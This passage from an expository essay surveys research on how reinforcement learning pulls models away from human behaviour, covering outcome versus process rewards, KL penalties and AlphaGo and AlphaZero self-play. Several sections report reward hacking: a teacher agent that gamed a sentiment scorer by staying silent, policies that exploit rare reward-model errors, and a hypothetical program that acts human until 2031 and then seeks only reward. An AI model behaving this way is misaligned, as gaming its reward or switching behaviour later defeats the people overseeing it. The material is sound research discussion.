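$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The $1/\alpha$ term reflects the difficulty of finding a correct response, and the $1/\varepsilon$ term reflects the difficulty of making success reliable. If the base model succeeds once in a hundred tries, finding a correct response takes little search. If it does no better than guessing, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$ and $1/\alpha$ becomes $k^N$, where $k$ is the number of possible tokens and $N$ is the length of the response. With 32 possible tokens and a response of 128 tokens, $k^N$ is about 5 × 10¹⁹².

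This creates a barrier when developers want a low error rate across all prompts, because the number of reward checks needed then depends on the prompts where the base model is weakest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that ordinary supervised pretraining on $n$ examples reduces the error to about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$, but pushing it much lower with outcome rewards can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with response length. They also prove that no other way of using the outcome reward does substantially better in the worst case, and that no pretraining method avoids the problem. In that worst case, the model has learned nothing useful about the prompts it still can't solve after pretraining, so it does no better on them than random guessing.

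*Process rewards*, which give the model feedback after every token on whether the response is still on track, remove the need for exponentially many attempts. Similarly, a thief facing a combination lock with 128 dials of 32 positions each has to try whole combinations if the lock gives no sign until every dial is right. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief can set the dials one at a time.

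| Feedback and starting point | Search term in the cost | Value for N = 128, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, base model succeeds 1% of the time | 1/α | 100 |
| Outcome reward, base model no better than guessing | $k^N$ | about 5 × 10¹⁹² |
| Process reward, base model no better than guessing | $Nk$ | 4,096 |

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the theory on a synthetic task of this size. Its prompts clustered around 32 typical cases, and in four of them the model's probability of producing the correct response after pretraining was below 10⁻¹². Training with outcome rewards ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each. That is about four million attempts, so the model had almost no chance of producing any of these four responses. Their probabilities stayed near zero with outcome rewards but rose with process rewards.

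For the ten-step proof, a checker that approved each correct step would cut the search from about ten billion attempts to about a hundred. The theorem assumes that this checker is never wrong, but someone has to provide it. A checker built by people will most easily approve steps that people already regard as progress, so process rewards could extend the range of problems a model can solve while keeping its methods recognisable.

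The theory leaves out several properties of real language models. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, and their probabilities add up. A model that reasons in writing can reach the same answer through many texts, so its chance of success may be far higher than the probability of any single text. Real training also changes the features, not just the weights, so practice on easy problems may give a model new ways of representing hard ones. This cannot happen in the theory's simplified model.

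Even in the simplified model, all prompts share the same weights, so what the model learns on one can help with another. The exponential training requirement arises in the worst case, when nothing learned on the solvable prompts helps with the unsolved ones. School mathematics seems far from that case, since most steps in hard problems also appear in easier ones. The theorem probably applies better to an isolated trick that a model can't practise on easier problems.

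### A small divergence can permit inhuman behaviour

Rare strategies may be hard to find in training, but the KL penalty alone is a weak guarantee that a model will behave like the people it learned from, because it measures distance from a model of human behaviour that can be wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a capable optimiser exploits errors in the model of human behaviour.

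A trained model can be close to its base model, and the base model close to the human it imitates, while the trained model's KL divergence from the human is infinite. Suppose a human assistant never deletes a client's files, and a base model trained to imitate the assistant deletes them 1% of the time. The divergence of the assistant's policy from the base model's is 0.01, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. A trained model that behaves exactly like the base model has zero divergence from it and incurs no KL penalty. But its divergence from the human assistant is infinite, because it sometimes does what the assistant never would.

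Imitation training leaves such gaps because it penalises a predictor only slightly for giving a small probability to things people never do. In unfamiliar situations, the predictor should give those things some probability, because its data don't rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight, halving it for each extra bit of length.

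One such program might be "act as a person would until 2031, then do whatever earns the most reward". No data from before 2031 can distinguish it from "act as a person would", so the predictor must keep giving it some weight. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the program keeps about $2^{-100}$ of the weight of the simpler one. An agent that switches to pure reward-seeking in 2031 then incurs a total divergence of about 69 nats, however long it continues. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.00007 nats per action. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for any event that has not yet happened and that a short program can describe. More human data narrows this gap only as simple events occur, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly.

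To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, to play a teacher chatting with a student. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but either the penalty stopped restraining the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They therefore limited the total divergence in each chat to a fixed amount.

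With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Nearly all the divergence came in the first few turns. After a series of blank lines, the base model also assigned high probability to more blank lines, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence with only moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model's above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

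A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a trained model to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's hesitant remarks with repeated silence, so the agents were probably further from human behaviour than from the base model's. The silence was harmless and easy to recognise in the transcripts. The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem concerns strategies that are simple to describe because they maximise reward, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Solomonoff induction also assigns probability to a far wider range of possibilities than any trained network does.

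### Rare, enormous errors in the reward

Even a base model that imitated people perfectly would not remove the problem if the reward were faulty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a reward that equals the true quality of a response plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

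Suppose the base model's responses have reward errors above any large value $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that raises that frequency to 1% gains about 10 points of average reward or more, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above one million once in 100,000 responses gains at least as much, at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so true quality has not improved. If the errors were normally distributed, raising their average by 10 standard deviations would take a divergence of 50 nats.

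When errors become rare quickly and are unrelated to quality, the ideal policy's true quality rises without limit as β falls, provided quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. They give an example in which the scorer judges excellent and terrible responses exactly but makes errors on ordinary ones, overrating them as often as it underrates them. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary responses that the scorer overrated.

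They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, the networks that score responses during training, and mostly found scores that looked normally distributed. A search for texts with unusually high scores found some, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case cannot occur when rewards have an upper limit. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.07. This limit applies to most tasks with verifiable rewards, though limited rewards did not prevent the silent teacher, whose divergence was far larger.

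Both results show that certain policies exist within a small divergence, not that training will find them. No plausible amount of sampling will turn up a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so a model won't find brilliant solutions that rare, or learn to exploit errors in its reward that are equally rare. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. Silence was probably easier to find because each empty turn brought some reward, so the agent could approach it gradually.

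Replacing KL divergence with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance works worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly. A KL penalty at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

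Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model. The new model would give each action the lowest probability it has under any leading account of how a person would act, rather than averaging over all plausible accounts, and would use the leftover probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, such a model never assigns an action a higher probability than the person would, so staying close to the model means staying at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to build one efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour in this way could limit what a superhuman system achieves. For example, such an imitator trained on professional Go would give almost no probability to a move that professionals never play, even if the move wins.

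## Go and chess programs trained with and without human games

The network that suggested AlphaGo's moves imitated people less closely than the one Cohen and colleagues propose. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a move to which this network had assigned a very low probability of being played by a person, and won the game. By the end of 2017, DeepMind had built some successors that started from human games and others that started from the rules alone. Comparing them is close to a natural experiment on whether a human-data prior keeps a planner near human play, although DeepMind usually changed other parts of the program along with the data.

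### Why AlphaGo kept the weaker network

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's first network on 30 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server. On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. Among networks trained to imitate people, a few percentage points of extra accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

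The developers then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against its own earlier versions. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that runs 100,000 simulations per move. But AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the weaker original network, which was trained on human games.

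Silver and colleagues suggest that people pick out "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For example, if a human-trained network gives its top move a prior of 0.5 and a good alternative 0.05, the search in an even position first tries the alternative after about 10 visits to the top move. If a reinforcement-trained network gives them priors of 0.95 and 0.002, that takes about 475 visits. The developers presumed this explanation and did not test it, but it fits the narrowing that theory predicts when training maximises expected reward.

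The network that imitated human play was the better source of candidate moves, but a value network trained on the reinforcement-trained network's games judged positions better than one trained on the imitator's games.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, in open space. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an earlier version and then advised the AlphaGo team, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful.

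The first-hand source for the famous figure is Google's account of the match, which says the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Later retellings have changed its meaning. For example, IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) says AlphaGo determined that one in 10,000 human players would have played the move. The figure is a network's estimate for one position, not a count of players. That network was trained mostly on amateur games from KGS, so its estimate is an imperfect guide to what a professional would do.

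David Silver, who led the project, looked up the one-in-ten-thousand figure in the control room after the game. In *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), Silver explains that AlphaGo calculates how likely a human is to make each move and that this "guides the moves it considers". In the published design, only the policy network trained on human moves fits that description, so the figure was almost certainly the move's prior.

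For AlphaGo to play the move, its search had to visit it despite the low prior and then evaluate the resulting positions as good. The program had two hours of thinking time and 48 of Google's specialised chips, so it could run far more than the few thousand simulations needed to reach a move with this prior in an even position. Silver gave no visit counts, and the move's values have to be inferred. The blogger Kat Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the high value must have come from the value network, because the simple policy that played quick games to the end had learned from human positions.

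That is plausible, since this version's value network had learned over several rounds from fast games between copies of the whole program. But the quick games could also have helped, because they ended in a real score, and a strong move can raise that score even when ordinary human moves follow it.

KataGo, a later program that learned Go through self-play, would also have played move 37, but only after exchanging one more pair of moves, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). The move was therefore probably not just a quirk of AlphaGo's networks.

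Google gives the same odds, one in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match. AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, but its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate didn't fall sharply until move 87, according to tweets by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). We would expect this if the low prior had kept the search away from Lee's move and the value network had also misjudged the resulting positions, but the tweets don't establish that the prior had this effect. Lee found the move, so people can find strategies even when a model of human play gives them a very low probability.

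Much of AlphaGo's play was familiar, though its admirers tended to forget this. Fan praised it as "unconstrained by human biases" (quoted in Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*), and Google DeepMind (2017) credited its style to "a lack of preconceptions", but every move it considered entered the search with a prior learned from people. Fan's commentary on one of its practice games, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, notes that it repeatedly preferred the Chinese opening, a standard human system. The same game contains a 20th move so odd that Fan assures readers it is not a misprint.

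### One network, two kinds of training

For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design in 2017, one on human games from KGS and the other, AlphaGo Zero's own, through self-play. Each network then guided the same kind of search.

The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Even after three days, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted professional moves less accurately than the other player's network.

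| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won professional games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25 in the last column. The self-play networks were better at predicting who would win professional games, although they had never seen any and were worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

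AlphaGo Zero played better than the network trained on human games but predicted professionals' moves less accurately, which Silver and colleagues took as a sign that it might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play. The results are also consistent with a smaller difference. A random choice among 250 legal moves would match the professional's move 0.4% of the time. The network with no human data matched it 49% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the network trained on human games. The larger, much stronger self-play network agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one. The two runs differed in both network size and training time, so the cause of the increase is unclear, but these results give no sign that the program moved steadily away from human choices as it got stronger.

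The comparison was also an imperfect test of the data. The human-trained network learned from the single move played in each position, mostly by amateurs, while AlphaGo Zero's learned from how each search distributed its visits across the possible moves. When training on human games, the developers also gave value errors only a hundredth of the usual weight, to stop the network from memorising results. Better human data, or search results attached to human positions, might have produced a stronger player. The results therefore suggest that imitating these games was worse than self-play, but they are weaker evidence that human games are a poor source of knowledge.

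*Joseki*, sequences of corner moves that Go experts regard as fair to both sides, show in more detail how AlphaGo Zero's play developed. During three days of training, the program discovered five common joseki without having seen them, including the small avalanche. That alone is weak evidence of convergence, because the developers recorded the first time each sequence appeared, and a program that plays millions of games will try many sequences once.

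After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a sequence that is also common among professionals, an invasion of the corner at the point three lines from each edge. It had found this sequence on its own, and it later found a new variation that it played more often.

The program learned Go in an order that was only partly human. After three hours of training, it greedily tried to capture stones, as beginners do. But it was slow to understand ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, which people learn in their first lessons. People can follow a ladder as a simple repeated pattern, but the network started without that idea and had to connect stones at opposite ends of the board, which may be why it took so long.

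### AlphaGo Master and the case for a human ceiling

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and won them all. The two programs differed in network design as well as in their use of human data, so the score alone can't show the effect of removing human data. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained the old and new networks on the same self-play games. The newer type of network added more than 600 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess and Go, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games, so a gain of 1,200 points would produce a lopsided match even if both programs had learned from the same games.

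AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm, search method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. In January 2017, it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

| Program | Role of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Policy network began with human moves | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Policy network began with human moves | 3,739 |
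| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Training began with human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, about as many as expected from a 327-point rating lead. Master's training on human games may account for some of that gap. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board as input and played quick games to the end when evaluating positions, and either feature could have held it back. To isolate the effect of human games, DeepMind would have had to train two otherwise identical programs, one with human games and one without. Preferably, it would have trained each several times, since runs of the same program can differ.

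Master's record is also evidence against the simple idea that starting from human games limits a program to human strength. Master started from human games, continued with self-play and search, and became so strong that the world's best professionals did not win any of their 60 games against it. Silver and colleagues warn at the start of their paper that expert data may limit the performance of systems trained on it, which is a fair concern about imitation alone. Human data may still have limited Master, but only at a level well above human play.

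Human games can also influence a program indirectly. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017 had trained entirely on games that earlier versions played against themselves, according to a talk by Silver that Okun reported for the American Go Association. Those earlier versions had started by training on human moves. A training set without human games can therefore still reflect human preferences, but nobody has measured how much of those preferences survived the later rounds of training.

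### Chess openings from a blank start

DeepMind next applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after four hours of training, AlphaZero was outplaying Stockfish, a champion chess program with a human-designed evaluation function. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

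In self-play, AlphaZero also discovered and frequently played all 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. Because the comparison started from a list of popular human openings, it could not reveal openings that AlphaZero played often but people ignored. It does show that a program can find large parts of human opening practice without human games.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how widely AlphaZero and human players spread their choices of White's first move. They used *entropy*, which is zero when a player always makes the same move and rises as the choices even out. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

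| Player | Entropy of the first move, in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million training steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Human players at first overwhelmingly preferred 1.e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, and added other first moves over five centuries. AlphaZero instead started with all 20 legal first moves and discarded most of them. It gave them nearly equal probability for about 25,000 training steps, then settled on 1.e4 and 1.d4, the corresponding advance of the queen's pawn, over the next 30,000 or so. During roughly the same period, the combined probability of its four main replies to 1.e4, all familiar to human players, rose from 20% to 80%.

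The two histories thus start far apart in breadth and move toward each other, but the final figures are not fully comparable. AlphaZero's policy reflects training games with added noise and some random choice of moves, so it keeps a little probability on every move. The human figure for the early centuries rests on only 135 recorded games. These problems are too small to explain the difference in direction, but they may account for the remaining difference in breadth, about seven effective moves against four.

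McGrath and colleagues also asked whether the internal activity of AlphaZero's network contained human chess concepts. Using simple linear formulas, they recovered more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position from that activity. Their estimates of how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation settled near the values that chess books teach. Material emerged first in training, followed by king safety and mobility. The linear formulas establish only correlation, since a concept can be readable from a network that does not use it.

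Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik could also follow the network's development, even though no human had taught it. He received random samples of 100 games between successive versions and described what each had learned before seeing any of the measurements. He said the version at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material in complex exchanges, and the version at 64,000 steps handled attacks on the king better than its predecessor.

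### Differences between runs of the same program

AlphaZero may prefer an unusual opening for reasons other than the absence of human games in its training. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine its starting weights and random choices, and compared how each version answered the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black can reply with the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight, or with the more traditional pawn move that attacks the bishop.

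| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin defence (knight to f6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Traditional reply (pawn to a6) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Chess theory long rated the Berlin slightly worse for Black, but it became fashionable after Kramnik championed it. AlphaZero's first run settled on the traditional reply, while the second, under the same conditions, settled on the Berlin. On its own, the second run might have suggested that learning without human games freed AlphaZero from an old prejudice. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so it is unsurprising that training could settle on either.

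The search rule helps to explain why the runs ended so far apart. If two moves have equal values, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to their priors, and training then reproduces those priors. But suppose two moves each have a prior of 0.5, and one run's estimates of their values differ by two percentage points. With 800 simulations and the same exploration constant as in the earlier examples, the favoured move gets about 63% of the visits. If the next network copies that share and the estimates stay the same, the share rises to 74% in the next round and passes 90% in the fifth. Exploration noise slows this process, but a small error in the estimates, in either direction, can still produce a strong preference.

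At this position, the KL divergence of the first run's policy from the second's is about 3.2 nats, counting all replies outside the table as a single move. That is large by the standards researchers use for language models, even though both runs used the same rules and algorithm and no human data. A gap of 3.2 nats between a human-trained program and AlphaZero at this position would therefore not by itself show human influence.

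### How much of the agreement comes from the game

People and AlphaZero share many chess strategies that neither learned from the other. The obvious explanation is that they play the same game. If losing a rook for nothing usually loses the game, any learner that improves by winning will learn to protect its rooks.

The seeds experiment varied the run but kept the rules fixed. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) varied the rules instead. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, using the same settings each time. One variant forbids castling, the move that shelters the king. Others let pawns step sideways or backwards, or let players capture their own pieces.

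Small changes to the rules produced different strategies. The relative values of the pieces shifted, and the same opening could be sound in one variant and much worse in another. The new kinds of move appeared in a large share of games, often several times per game. In the variant where pawns can advance only one square at a time, Black can safely put a knight on an edge square that would look wrong in ordinary chess, because the White pawn that would normally attack two knights at once can't get there in one move.

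The program, settings and amount of training were the same throughout, so those differences must come mainly from the rules. The rules of ordinary chess are therefore a good explanation for much of what AlphaZero and human players share, including piece values and the main openings. This also means that a human-like opening is limited evidence of how a program was trained. An observer who did not know that AlphaZero learned without human games might think it had picked up 1.e4 from them.

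When several moves are about equally good, the rules of the game do less to determine which one players favour, and history or chance can decide. Human players favoured 1.e4 for centuries, and different AlphaZero runs came to prefer different moves in the Ruy Lopez. A human-data prior should therefore last longest in choices that hardly affect the result, because self-play does little to change it there, and fade fastest where the familiar move loses games. AlphaGo Zero's corner openings fit this pattern if its new variation was stronger than the professional one. Its later preference for the new variation suggests that it was, but only a controlled match between the two could confirm it.

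AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie also suggests convergence. CGTN's *World top weiqi player Ke Jie loses 2nd match against AlphaGo* reports that in the second game, which Ke lost, the DeepMind team found that AlphaGo agreed with every move he had made up to about the 50th stone. This is not independent evidence of convergence, because Master's 60 games had been public since January and professionals had been studying them, so some of the agreement may have come from Ke learning from AlphaGo.

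### When people learn from the programs

Human play changed after 2016, so what counts as a familiar move changed too. An interview in Communications of the ACM mentions several books on how people can use AlphaGo's strategies, and says AlphaZero often sacrifices material for a long-term advantage in ways that shock chess players. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until move 37 changed his mind.

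In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 with the alternatives to each move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

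The obvious explanation is that players imitated the programs, though a historical record can't rule out others, such as better training methods that spread at the same time. Whatever the cause, a move that looked strange beside human games from 2015 may be routine beside those from 2021, so comparing a program with recent games will understate how far it had departed from human play at the time it was developed.

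In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's knowledge directly to human players. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to chess ideas, and kept those that another network could learn and that seemed to go beyond human games. They then found positions that illustrated each idea. Four grandmasters tried some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better when they tried new ones.

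AlphaZero learned without human games, and some of its ideas appear to have been new, yet strong players could apply at least part of them after a short lesson. This is evidence against the view that a strategy learned without people must be incomprehensible to them. However, four players are too few to show how widely such teaching would work, and practice with unusual positions may have helped them regardless of the concepts.

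### What exact rules and cheap simulation make possible

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because the rules provided almost everything it would otherwise have had to learn from them. Its developers gave it the legal moves, an exact way to compute the position after each one, and a scoring rule for finished games. They also built in the fact that rotated or reflected Go positions are equivalent. The rules let the search explore continuations without error and ensured that every finished game was scored reliably.

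Self-play could also generate games in very large numbers. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games containing about 735 million positions, roughly 25 times as many as the human positions that trained AlphaGo's first network. The 40-day run produced 29 million games. For chess, Tomašev and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play in a day. This speed let them explore nine variants that had no substantial human record. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games, so the hardware was expensive, but no person had to play or judge any of the games.

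Self-play also gives an untrained program its first successes. In Go, even a game between two random players has a winner, because the half point in White's compensation rules out a draw. The program therefore wins half its games from the start, and each result gives some information about which moves were better. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too hard or too easy. A mathematical proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, but an untrained program that submits random proofs to it will fail every time.

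## Experiments that strengthen or weaken the pull toward human behaviour

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero differed in more than their use of human games, so it is hard to say what the human games contributed. A cleaner test is to keep the human-trained network and change only how strongly it restrains the planner. Jacob, Wu and colleagues ran such tests in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They wanted programs that play well and play like people, so they measured both.

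### Search that stays near human moves

The chess experiments used Maia, a set of networks from other researchers, each trained on about 10 million online games to imitate players of a particular rating. The Go experiments used a network trained for the study on about 73,000 professional games. Both added the kind of tree search that AlphaGo Zero uses, with 50 simulations per move. The prior and the value estimate both came from human games.

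They then varied $c$, the constant that multiplies the prior in the search's scoring rule. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this kind of search approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty, with a coefficient of about $c/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits. A higher $c$ therefore keeps the search closer to the human network, while a longer search lets it move further away. With 49 visits, the coefficient is about 1.4 when $c$ is 10 and about 0.07 when $c$ is 0.5.

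The table's chess columns refer to the network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. The win rates are against the same network without search, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Setting | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
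| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Loosening the tie, down to $c = 2$, made the programs both stronger and better at predicting people. This is probably because an imitation network captures what a player sees at a glance, but good players also look ahead, and a little search supplies some of that lookahead. The gains from search fit this explanation. For players rated about 1100, search improved prediction by at most 0.2 percentage points. For the 1900 group, the gain grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. A planner that departs from a model of human play can therefore match human play more closely than the model does.

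Below $c = 2$, strength kept rising while prediction accuracy fell. In chess it fell by only about two points, but the experiment could hardly have produced a large drop, because the value estimates also came from human data and 50 simulations leave little room for improbable moves. Jacob and colleagues also tested KataGo networks, which learned by self-play, on the professional Go games. These networks predicted about 35% to 43% of the moves, far below every setting in the table. Most of the gap between human-trained and self-trained players therefore lies outside the range this experiment tested.

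### The same penalty in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player who never cooperates seldom wins. Most of these experiments used the *no-press* version, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. The players' scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

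On each turn, the program from Jacob and colleagues takes up to 30 likely actions for every player from a network that imitates people. It then adjusts each player's probabilities over many rounds, favouring actions that would have done well against the other players. Each player's objective is the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the imitation network's policy. An action that adds one percentage point to the expected score becomes about 1.1 times as likely relative to the alternatives when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ is 0.001.

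With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In games among a mixed pool of agents, it averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the search without the penalty (each with a standard error of 0.7 points) and 7.9% for the imitation network alone. The advantage over unpenalised search is therefore small and uncertain, but the penalty clearly didn't make the program much weaker.

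Human habits still influenced the search when λ was set to zero, because the 30 candidate actions came from the imitation network. Researchers had to train a Diplomacy player from scratch to see how one plays without that network.

### When self-play is enough

Go and chess are *two-player zero-sum* games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. If such a game is balanced, a player can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, however strangely that opponent plays. Self-play that converges on this strategy therefore needs no information about how people play.

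The guarantee fails when players need allies. Suppose two Diplomacy players can capture a province only if one attacks and the other supports, and either could take either role. People might have settled on the northern player attacking, while a program trained against its own copies settles on the southern one. Each convention works among players who share it, but when the program plays with people, either both units attack without support or both support an attack that nobody makes. More self-play would not help, because the program's copies never expose the problem. The guarantee fails here even though Diplomacy's scores add up to a constant, so it also depends on there being only two sides. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case, since agents that learned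 to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Several of the same researchers had already tried one self-play method on both kinds of game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Finding good actions was hard because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal actions on a turn. In one position, only two Austrian actions could dislodge a critical French unit, and random sampling would find one about once in a million tries. DORA searched for new actions by making small local changes to ones that already looked good.

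In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games with top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. The seven-player results were very different. The table shows how one copy of an agent scored against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that searches with human-trained networks. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games and improved its value estimates through self-play, but during training it still took its candidate actions from the original human-trained network.

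| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

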